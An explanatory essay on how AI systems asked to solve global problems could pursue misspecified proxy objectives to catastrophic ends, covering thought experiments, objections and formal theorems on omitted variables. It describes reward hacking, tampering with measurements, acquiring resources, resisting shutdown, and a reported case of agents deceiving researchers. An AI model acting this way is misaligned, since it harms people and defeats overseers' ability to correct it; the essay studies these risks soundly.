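# How AI systems asked to solve global problems could undermine the conditions for human survival

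## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a very capable system, asked to fix a global problem, could achieve the stated goal in a way that destroys something people need to live. The usual example involves carbon dioxide. Wells's *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* recounts a BBC Radio 4 interview in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined a future climate control system tasked with returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration. The system works out that the easiest way is to get rid of the people. Russell added that if its designers rule out killing, it might persuade people to have fewer children, and the population would still eventually reach zero. Russell (2019) put the same case in the *New York Times* as a question about a superintelligence,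 meaning a hypothetical AI system more capable than humans in virtually all domains. Critics doubt that such a capable system would misinterpret its instructions so badly.

A less dramatic version of the argument starts from methods that already exist. The climate scientist Johan Rockström has argued that limiting global warming requires removing ten billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air every year, according to the Centre for Climate Repair's *Climate Repair at COP30*. Professor Henderson explained in the University of Oxford's *ONE Annual Lecture 2026* (2026) that only underground rock formations and the oceans could hold such amounts for long. One way to use the oceans is to make seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. This technique has so far removed about 2,500 tonnes, one four-millionth of Rockström's yearly figure, and researchers know too little about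 its environmental consequences. An AI system that scored plans by tonnes removed might use the technique on a large scale before anyone knew how it affected the sea.

### What an objective counts and what it leaves out

An objective is the measure an AI system uses to rank possible outcomes or actions. For the climate system, it might be the distance between the current concentration of carbon dioxide and the pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million, with a smaller distance scoring higher. Optimisation means searching among possible actions for those that score highest. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses the term "standard model of AI" for the arrangement in which people define a fixed objective and the machine optimises it.

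A proxy objective is the objective that designers actually give a system or train it on, and it only approximates what people want. For example, a target of 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide stands in for a climate that people and their crops can live in. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses *r\** for the function that scores every outcome by the designer's true preferences and *r̂* for the proxy. The system picks the course of action with the highest expected *r̂*, but *r\** determines how good the outcome is for the designer.

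The two functions can differ without causing a problem. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if the proxy equals the true measure multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, both rank all plans in the same order, so the same plan scores highest on both. The problem arises when the plan that scores highest on the proxy is one that people would find unacceptable.

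That can happen through an omitted variable, a feature of the world that people care about but the proxy objective leaves out. In Russell's example the omitted variable is the number of people alive, and in the ocean version it is the state of marine life. Such omissions are common. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes how some self-driving cars drive so cautiously, and brake so often, that their passengers feel sick. Programmers who try to list everything a passenger wants always leave something out.

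When a system pursues an objective, a side effect is any consequence that the objective does not take into account. Many are trivial. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. They call a result detrimental when it is worse than if nobody had deployed the system, and catastrophic only when it is much worse.

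The side effects at issue here affect the conditions for human survival, meaning what people need to survive as a species: breathable air, tolerable temperatures, food and water. Natural systems supply most of this. Oxygen cycles between land, oceans and atmosphere, as described in a speech on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. Food and water depend on plants, insects, rivers and seas. Marklund and colleagues observe that people evolved where there was already oxygen and did not have to arrange for it. Such conditions are easy to forget when writing an objective for an AI system because hardly anyone has ever had to ask for them.

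Designers could avoid much of this by scoring a system's actions directly, for instance by training it to imitate what people do, but they would lose most of what makes the technology attractive. A consequentialist objective scores only outcomes, so a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, as Marklund and colleagues note. Because such an objective doesn't restrict how the system achieves the outcome, it also allows extreme methods.

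Two further terms describe how proxies fail. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI training, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes along with real quality early on, but a model can come to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy objective by means its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the known cases into two overlapping groups, those where the scoring rule is at fault and those where the rule is reasonable but a bug or gap in the surroundings lets the system bypass the task. An AI system asked to reduce atmospheric carbon would exploit the scoring rule if it removed the people, and the surroundings if it tampered with the measuring stations and left the carbon in the air. The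 first case is more worrying because the system would actually have met its objective.

### The seven steps

1. People state a task broadly. They ask for an end to climate change or to a disease and leave the means open, because if they knew the means they would have less need of the system.
2. The proxy objective leaves out things people care about, including some of the conditions for human survival.
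3. A strong search turns up means that no person would have considered.
4. The plan that scores highest damages one of the omitted variables.
5. Nobody listed that damage beforehand, so no rule or test stands in its way.
6. Nobody stops the plan, or reverses its effects, in time.
7. The harm reaches everyone, including people far from where it began.

If all seven steps hold, a system that did what its objective rewarded will have undermined the conditions for human survival. But Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in a chain like this needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not necessarily support the rest. Documented reward hacking, for example, is relevant to steps 2 to 4 but barely to step 7. If, purely for illustration, each step had a four-in-five chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the whole chain would hold about one time in five. The steps may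 also share causes. For instance, a search strong enough to find strange means (step 3) may also produce plans that are hard to interrupt (step 6).

Step 4 needs qualification, because whether an omission from the objective is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available. A chess program's objective omits ecology, but this does no harm because none of the program's actions can affect ecosystems. Testing may not show whether an omission is dangerous, since an error that looks small on the tested examples can be much larger for the plans that optimisation later finds.

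On step 5, Russell claims in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that people can neither specify an objective completely and correctly nor anticipate the harms that a superhuman system would cause at global scale. The argument requires only one fatal omission that everybody missed. To avoid depending on lists at all, some researchers propose an impact penalty, a term added to the objective that lowers the system's score for changing the world more than necessary.

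Step 6 often rests on the idea of an instrumental goal, such as acquiring energy or computers, which a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Russell argues that a superintelligent system would try to prevent itself from being switched off, even without any wish to live, because it cannot meet its objective when it is off. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious, arguing that an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a trained system will act on it, let alone succeed. A system does not strictly need to resist shutdown to cause lasting harm, because some effects are slow to show and hard to undo. If its plan has already altered an ocean's chemistry, switching the system off would not by itself reverse the change.

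Step 7 is the hardest to establish, because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and a catastrophe that killed a great many of them would still not be extinction. Opinions differ widely on how likely extinction is. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, says it expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability.

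### Misuse, malice and incompetence

People often confuse this worry with others that call for different remedies, such as misuse. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Someone who asks a system to reduce carbon dioxide, by contrast, means well. Guarding against one danger can also worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

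The argument does not assume that the AI hates people. Marklund and colleagues compare it to people cutting down a rainforest, who have nothing against the animals in it. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) likewise treats obedience as a greater danger than rebellion, and gives "solve climate change" as an instruction that a system might carry out by reducing the population. A system can also behave well in training but turn out to have learned a different goal, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misgeneralisation. But the climate example requires only what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls goal misspecification, a mismatch between the objective given to an AI and the developer's intention.

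Incompetence is harder to separate. Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility company that puts a coding agent in charge of its power grid's software. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, so the grid would work much as before. They argue that the danger arises when the agent is extraordinarily competent, good enough to raise its score by extreme means.

But a system can be good at a task without knowing the consequences of its actions, so a lethal side effect could fall under either of two categories that Shah and colleagues separate. They distinguish misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, from mistakes, where it does not know, as when an agent running a grid burns out a transmission line that needed maintenance. They consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely, because ordinary safety engineering,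 such as testing, works well against them. If an AI system working on the climate cannot foresee what its plan does to the sea, the effect is a mistake, and their argument is somewhat reassuring, though less so for a plan that nobody can try out on a small scale. If the system does foresee the damage but its objective gives the damage no weight, better forecasting will not help. Russell is describing this second case when he says that such problems are "none of its concern".

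### Proposing a plan and carrying one out

The seven steps differ depending on whether people or the AI system acts. A system might only propose a plan, which people then examine, fund and carry out. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal itself, for instance by running software. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a model's output, whether a recommendation or an action, has consequences only through the permissions and institutions around it.

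If an AI system only advises, people can object before anything happens. No government would adopt a plan to remove its population, so the most notorious version of Russell's example would be rejected. But a harmful plan could still be approved if reviewers cannot see the harm. A plan that affects ocean chemistry could be an example, since even specialists lack the knowledge to judge it. Persuasion is another difficulty. In Russell's second variant, the system kills nobody, and people carry out the plan by choosing to have fewer children.

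People have to do much of the reviewing of an agent's work either in advance, by setting its objective and the limits on what it may do, or during the work, by watching it. The grid example shows how weak that protection can be. Marklund and colleagues have their coding agent maximise a proxy built from the number of outages and the results of periodic simulation tests. These are sensible things to measure, but they leave out most of what a town uses electricity for.

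### What companies say they want from AI

The first step is already part of one company's business plan, at least for disease. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Anthropic's model Claude had just discovered a molecular machine that may represent a new way of editing genes. In November, ahead of the company's stock market listing, Amodei went further, telling investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past within ten years. A Korean report, *Anthropic CEO: Cancer and Alzheimer's to Become Relics of the Past Within Ten Years* (Park, 2026), adds that Anthropic has been buying biotechnology start-ups, has begun its own search for new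 drugs and has opened a laboratory in San Francisco. In August Amodei had conceded that talk of AI curing cancer strikes most people as deceptive, and that the best answer to sceptics would be to cure it.

Other developers also have results and broad aims. Shah and colleagues credit AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, with a grasp of proteins far beyond any human's. They also find it plausible that by 2030 AI will match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The money at stake makes broad requests likely. Russell calculated that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable, sustainable standard of living would raise world output almost tenfold, a gain worth $13.5 quadrillion in present value.

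Many doctors do not believe the medical timetable. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reported that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and other physicians call it impossible. Pharmaceutical executives similarly said in Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that AI cannot bypass clinical trials and regulatory approval. Their objection is about speed, but it also bears on steps 5 and 6. In a trial, researchers give a drug to a limited number of people and watch for harms, including unpredicted ones, before everyone else can take it. A plan for the whole atmosphere cannot be tested this way, because there is no second atmosphere to compare it with.

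## Thought experiments and the objection that a clever machine would know better

Nobody has yet put an AI system in charge of the climate, so the argument has developed largely through invented cases. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), contains an early set. Wiener was replying to people who thought a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it. His counterexample was a draughts program at IBM that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. According to the New Statesman, Arthur Samuel's draughts program demonstrated this on television in 1956. Wiener concluded that machines can exceed their designers' limitations, and that this makes them dangerous as well as effective.

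### Wishes, bottles and a war game

Several of Wiener's examples are old stories in which magic takes people literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father gets the sum he asked for, but he hadn't thought to rule out getting it through his son's death. The sorcerer's apprentice does want the broom to fetch water, but he can't make it stop. Wiener adds that the boy might have drowned before finding the counter-spell if he had had to look it up in his master's library.

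The bottle factory example is less dramatic and more plausible. If someone programs the factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the machines off at any time during those months but didn't know there was a reason to. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the position of the limbs, so the patient cannot stand. An off switch is of little use to people who don't know when to use it. Wiener expected people to lack this knowledge often, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it.

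Wiener's war game comes closest to the subject of human survival. He supposes that learning machines decide when to launch the missiles in a nuclear war. The machines have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the rules for winning the game leave out survival, and so differ from what the country really wants, a machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. The machines could not learn to correct this mistake from experience, for the same reason that they could not train on real wars.

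King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat or drink. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an extract from the book *God AI*, uses his name for what happens when a badly thought-out prompt leads an advanced AI system to disaster. In the myth, a god lets Midas wash the gift away in a river, but the modern versions offer no such remedy. Russell remarks that people with three wishes always spend the third on undoing the first two. Someone who has changed the chemistry of an ocean may be unable to undo it.

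### Paperclips and a mathematical conjecture

In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. Wiener's factory owner would eventually have noticed the unsold stock, but in Bostrom's scenario no owner is left to notice, and the machine's goal sets no limit on the number of paperclips.

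In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that asking for exactly one million paperclips would not solve the problem, because the machine could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. It would keep checking, and keep building equipment to check with. The book also describes a machine whose only job is to settle a mathematical conjecture. It converts the solar system into computers to do so, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. The task is purely mathematical, so all the damage comes from the resources the calculation uses.

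Both cases depend on a machine that will do anything to increase its chance of success even slightly. A machine that only had to be 99.9 per cent sure of success would not need the extra equipment, although the extravagant plan would also meet that threshold. Real systems are also far from perfect optimisers. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Russell said that finding the best possible plan for many realistic problems would take billions of years of computing. He thought that neither people nor machines will ever be perfectly rational, and that the interesting question is how much closer machines can get.

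### The climate and the ocean

In Russell's climate example, designers forbid killing, and the system persuades people to have fewer children instead. This kind of patch, a rule that blocks one bad plan, doesn't change how the system scores the result. A world with fewer people still gets a better score, so the system looks for another way to reach one. If the designers also banned persuasion, the system might make it very expensive to raise a child. They would have to anticipate each method before the system found it. Wells brings up a broader rule, the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics from 1942, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Climate change and eliminating people both cause harm, so somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and which harm is worse.

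The example doesn't quite work if taken literally, though. Without people, emissions would stop, but carbon dioxide would not return to 280 parts per million on any useful timescale. In 2009 the climate scientist David Archer and colleagues estimated that 20 to 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air after the oceans have absorbed their share, which takes 200 to 2,000 years. A system that understood the carbon cycle would see that getting rid of people left it well short of its target, and that it would have to remove carbon from the air whether or not anyone was alive. Russell stipulates that the lethal plan is the best one, but a sceptic would want him to show that it is.

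Russell's ocean example, in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, avoids this difficulty. Someone asks a machine to counter the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry through an extremely fast reaction between sea and air. The reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. Their deaths are a by-product of the plan rather than its method, as they were in the climate case, so a rule against plans that work by killing people would not exclude it. Nothing in the request would have made anyone think of oxygen either. The example illustrates Russell's more general warning that a system may push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme.

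The reaction in Russell's example would have to use up much more than a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen to threaten everyone. With a quarter gone, someone at sea level would get about as much oxygen from each breath as people now get in Bogotá or in an airliner cabin. People in high towns in the Andes and Tibet would be in serious trouble, but most of humanity could go on breathing.

*Human Compatible* also describes a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to test millions of candidate drugs, so the harm comes from clinical trials, which are normally a safeguard.

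### Why large tasks call for energy, materials and computers

Suppose the AI system asked to fix the climate leaves people alone and removes carbon dioxide from the air. The concentration is now about 430 parts per million, so returning to 280 means removing roughly 1.2 trillion tonnes, plus whatever the oceans release along the way. At Rockström's rate of ten billion tonnes a year, that would take about 120 years. If the system scores higher for finishing sooner, it might work ten times as fast and finish in twelve. Today's machines for this use about 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, mostly as heat. At the faster rate they would use about 200 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, more energy than humanity now uses for everything. The system would have to build power stations on a scale nobody has attempted, or take energy that people depend on.

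Very little of this reasoning is specific to carbon. Energy, materials and computers are useful for almost any large task, so acquiring them is an instrumental goal for a system whatever its final goal is. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth* (2022) adds self-improvement, on the grounds that better problem-solving helps with many final goals. Staying switched on is also an instrumental goal, for the reason Russell gives.

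In September 2026, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave a warning that centred on instrumental goals, the subgoals an AI system works out for itself from the goals people give it. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he told the *Atlantic* that a system much smarter than people would often take control away from them, because "that's the way to get stuff done". Hinton thinks that even without a bad actor, such a system might come up with subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people. Wiener had noticed a related problem when he compared machines with slaves. He thought that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, and that the two do not go together.

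The strength of these incentives depends on the task. Acquiring resources takes time and attracts attention, and a system that only has to book a flight doesn't need a power station. So the reasoning applies better to global problems than to most of what people ask of AI today.

Getting hold of the world's energy also takes more than a good plan. The Point's *Build God, then we'll talk* (2026), a review of *God AI*, reports that Walsh accuses AI's boosters of overrating intelligence and playing down power. Walsh draws a comparison with corporations, which already achieve what no individual could, such as making an iPhone from scratch. A superintelligence without land, money, factories or permits would have to get them from somebody. But if a large company or a government ran the system, it would already have many of these.

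### The objection

The machines in these stories excel at chemistry or engineering but fail to understand a simple request, a combination many experts find absurd. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Russell quotes, considers it impossible for a program to be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal yet not understand the problems it is causing for people.

Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, made the point more fully in the 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker finds it odd to suppose that a machine could work out how to rewire brains and still cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In Pinker's view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker means in context and choosing well between conflicting goals, so engineers could not build an intelligent machine and forget to include these abilities. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responded to Russell's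 climate example in the *New York Times* in 2019. Mitchell argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated whole, in which emotions, desires and common sense cannot easily be separated. If that's right, it may be impossible to build a machine with superhuman abilities and no common sense.

Russell's own examples also support the objection. A system able to persuade everyone on Earth to stop having children would have to understand people extremely well, so it is hard to see how it could misunderstand an instruction about carbon dioxide. It would also have had to do many smaller jobs first. Russell told Carroll that "take me to the airport" does not mean at all costs. If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, the passenger does not want the driver to plunge into San Francisco Bay. A taxi company whose cars did so would quickly go out of business, and nobody would trust its software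 to manage the atmosphere. Pinker expects this kind of correction to be effective and says that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with serious risks from AI.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, sees no reason for AI systems to have destructive emotions or an instinct for self-preservation unless people build them in.

### Knowing about a harm and counting it

Russell replies to Brooks that a system can be fully aware of a harm and still give it no weight. If the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, as in the case Brooks describes, those problems must concern things that people value and the goal left out. The system may know about them, but they don't affect its score. Similarly, a human tax adviser can know exactly what a legislature meant by a rule and still recommend the loophole. Bostrom gave the same answer in *Superintelligence*. A machine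 whose goal is to make people happy might realise that its programmers never meant it to put electrodes in people's brains, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

The reply rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The answer to LeCun is similar, that nobody needs to build in self-preservation because it follows as a subgoal from almost any objective. Russell also observes that the culture of safety, where it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail, and that advanced societies still had Chernobyl and Fukushima.

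The reply to Brooks is logically valid. If a system optimises a fixed objective that leaves out people's welfare, its understanding of people will not protect them. But Russell assumes that the system's goal and its understanding are separate parts, and that designers fix the goal first. Mitchell doubts that the two would be so neatly separated in a real intelligence, and Russell's argument cannot settle this because it assumes the separation. His car example adds little, since a car can drive well without understanding anything about the people at the address.

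Russell's proposed remedy builds the objectors' idea into the goal. The system's objective would be to satisfy human preferences, and it would start out uncertain what those are. This uncertainty gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it believes a plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 to people and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 9 − 5 = 4. If it first lets people decide, and they stop the plan exactly when it is bad, the expected value is 9, because they avoid the loss. The advantage of letting people decide disappears if the system is already certain what they want.

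The advantage of asking also disappears if people can't judge the plan. If they approve or reject it as if by coin toss, the expected value of asking falls to 2, and the system would do better to act without asking. This is a serious limitation for plans involving oceans and atmospheres. Another difficulty is that people's preferences change. Russell acknowledges that a machine might make them easier to satisfy by gradually changing them, as a system that talks people out of having children would.

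### What language models change

When Brooks, Pinker and Russell had this argument, Russell at least was thinking of systems that optimise a fixed objective. Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which language models interpret well. A current model asked how to reduce carbon dioxide will suggest measures such as heat pumps, not killing people. The objectors were largely right on the narrow question of whether AI systems would understand what people mean.

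Hinton accepts that a more intelligent machine would understand what people meant. In the interview that Ma reports, he says a moderately intelligent agent with the task of reducing carbon dioxide concludes that it should get rid of people, while a "really smart" one realises that they wanted less carbon dioxide in order to have a better world to live in. He worries about what the smart agent does next. He says that the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal they have, and that people might be safer with more intelligent systems only if human well-being were their main concern. As evidence, he cites AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents understood their instructions, which were to find a way to exploit a software flaw, but they worked together and deceived human researchers to hide what they had done.

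It is harder to say where a language model's goals come from. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, agreed that such models do not optimise a fixed objective and said that this makes things worse. Developers train them to imitate people, people have goals, and the simplest way to imitate something with goals is to have goals too. The model would then pursue human goals for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. Russell's example is a chatbot that tries to talk a user into marriage, a normal human goal that is very odd in a machine.

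Russell's point about imitation is plausible, but it also supports the other side. Most people are horrified by the idea of wiping out humanity, and a system that absorbed human goals from human writing ought to have absorbed some of that horror. After imitation, though, developers reward models for results, such as passing a test or getting a good rating, and that brings back the proxy objective. A model might learn from this to do what its users mean, or it might learn to get high scores. The two mostly lead to the same behaviour in training, and a good understanding of people helps with both. So even if a model understands a request perfectly, that is weak evidence about which of them it has learned.

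The ocean example withstands these objections because it doesn't depend on the system misunderstanding anyone. A system that understands exactly what its users want and has the same goal could still release the catalyst if the reaction with oxygen were unknown. Understanding people well does not enable a system to predict how sea and air will react at an untested scale. Pinker and Mitchell's argument addresses a machine that removes people on purpose, but it does much less to address one that alters the whole atmosphere by mistake.

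### From possible to likely

These stories work best as counterexamples, because one coherent case is enough to refute a general claim. Anyone who believes that a harmless goal guarantees a harmless machine has to explain what is wrong with the paperclip example. Likewise, anyone who believes that a rule against killing would be enough has to answer the climate example. It shows that a machine forbidden to use one method can still have a reason to use another, but not that every possible rule would fail.

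The stories don't show how likely such an outcome is. Their writers decide how powerful the machine is, which plan scores highest and whether anybody interferes, and they choose the cases that end badly. Checking the details against actual figures changes some of them. Getting rid of people would be a poor way to restore the atmosphere, and most of humanity could survive losing a quarter of the oxygen. Neither correction removes the general worry, but both show how much a writer can settle simply by assuming it. Walsh looked for firmer evidence in the history of extinctions and other threats to the species and, according to The Point, found the lessons "disappointingly modest".

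Occasionally someone can turn a frightening story into an estimate. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about Bostrom's book, describes how in 1945, before the first atomic test, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen atoms can fuse and release a great deal of energy, so the question was reasonable. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for the goals an AI system picks up in training, or for the plans it will find when it pursues them.

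## Theorems about what an objective leaves out

Mathematicians can work out what would follow if an AI system pursued an objective that left something out, though no proof can settle which goals a system will pick up in training. Much of this work formalises a remark by Russell (2014) in *Of myths and moonshine*, his contribution to an online discussion. He wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the outcome highly undesirable. In the climate example, the objective depends on one variable, the concentration of carbon dioxide, and the remaining variables include everything else people value about the Earth.

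### When the remark holds

Russell offered no proof, and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objects in *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* that the claim is not obviously true. He imagines a system that can make 10 widgets with conventional methods, 15 with efficient ones, 30 with innovative ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world to turn the universe into widgets. If every extra widget raises the score, taking over the world is the best plan, but a system that only has to make 15 can run an efficient factory and leave everything else alone. The danger depends on how unusual the target value is, because reaching an unusual value takes more control over the world.

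The climate task is dangerous by this test. Its target concentration of 280 parts per million is fixed, but it is far from today's 430, and reaching it would take enormous effort.

Armstrong then argues that ordinary targets can be dangerous too. Suppose designers want 15 widgets and score the system by −(*w* − 15)², where *w* is the number it makes. Random events push production up and down, so the expected score has two parts:

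expected score = −(variance of *w*) − (average of *w* − 15)²

A well-run factory brings the second part to zero. After that, the system can raise its score only by making production unusually steady. Armstrong suggests it might build excess capacity, take control of its supply chains and remove any people who could interfere.

An AI system that had already brought carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million could have the same incentive. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, carbon dioxide rises and falls by six or seven parts per million every year, mainly because northern plants absorb it in the growing season. If designers scored the system on the squared difference between the carbon dioxide level and 280 at every moment, the seasonal change caused by plant growth would count as an error.

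But this incentive may be weak. If widget production has a standard deviation of 2, variance lowers the system's score by 4 points, so perfect steadiness can add at most 4, whereas the system that maximises widgets stands to gain 10⁶⁰. Even a small penalty for using resources could outweigh a gain of 4.

Russell's remark also depends on a connection between the variables. If changing an omitted variable doesn't improve the score, the system has no reason to change it. Anyone proving a theorem therefore has to specify what the system gains from such a change.

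### A model with one shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, make the connection a shared budget. In their model a person relies on a robot to change the world. The person values *L* attributes of the world, and each state *s* is a list of *L* numbers, one per attribute. A function *U(s)* scores states by the person's true preferences. It rises with every attribute, so more is always better. (Temperature fits only if the attribute is closeness to a comfortable temperature.)

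The robot can only reach states with *C(s)* ≤ 0, where *C* is a cost function that rises with every attribute. No attribute *i* can fall below its floor, *b*ᵢ.

The designer lists only *J* of the *L* attributes. The proxy objective rises with each listed attribute and does not depend on the others, called the omitted variables. Starting from the present state, the robot moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

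By Theorem 1, if the robot's path settles at a final state *s\**, every variable *k* that the designer left out falls to its minimum, so *s\**ₖ = *b*ₖ.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has reached the state with the highest proxy score, and one omitted attribute, say the cleanliness of rivers, is still above its minimum. The robot can lower that attribute by a small amount ε. Since higher levels of any attribute use more resources, this frees some, which the robot can use to raise a listed attribute by a small amount δ. The proxy rises with the listed attribute and does not include river cleanliness, so the new state scores higher than the supposed maximum. This holds however much people value clean rivers.

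### An example with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. Suppose also that no attribute can go below zero.

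| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A possible start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the first row, diversity and well-being start high, as they might if the site showed posts in chronological order. If the robot takes equally from these two and gives equally to the others, the true total first climbs from 16 to 20. As the robot continues, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout, and checking the true total early on would give them good reason to trust the proxy.

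If the fourth attribute were breathable air, a value of zero would mean that everyone was dead and the other attributes no longer mattered. The fall from 20 to 14.1, about 30 per cent, would then understate the loss, because adding attributes together assumes that enough of one can make up for having none of another. That is false of anything people need to live. Multiplying them would be more realistic here, and would give the designer's best state a score of 625 and the robot's final state zero. The robot would still behave in the same way, because its choices depend only on the proxy.

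### How large the loss can be

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad. The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case in which it isn't. Two attributes share the budget *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. If the floors are zero, the robot allocates the whole budget to *y*. This drives *x*, the attribute the proxy omits, to its floor, but true value reaches 10, the highest possible.

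Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true value *u*, however low, the set of states that are affordable (*C(s)* ≤ 0) and at least that good (*U(s)* ≥ *u*) is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction will either exceed the budget or bring true value below *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if, for every *u* and every proxy of this kind, a low enough floor under an omitted variable guarantees that optimisation eventually brings true value down to *u* or lower.

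In another of Neth's examples, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true value is *x* + *y*, and the robot maximizes the proxy *x*. The best state has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. If *y* can't go below zero, the robot ends with *x* at about 4.25 and a total of 4.25. If *y* can fall to −10, *x* ends at about 4.32 and the total at about −5.7, so the robot gives up ten more units of *y* for 0.07 of a unit of *x*. Lowering the floor to −100 brings the total to about −96, while *x* still doesn't reach 4.33.

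Neth has two objections to Theorem 2. The first is that a floor may be high enough to protect people. If the robot in the last example had started with 2 of each and a floor of zero, it would have raised the total from 4 to 4.25. The second is that compactness excludes any measure of true value that has a worst possible score. This is a serious restriction, because someone who regards extinction as the worst possible outcome, but a finite loss, cannot use the theorem. It also excludes the measure used by Marklund and colleagues, who ask how much information a designer would have to supply and let true value run only from −1 to 1.

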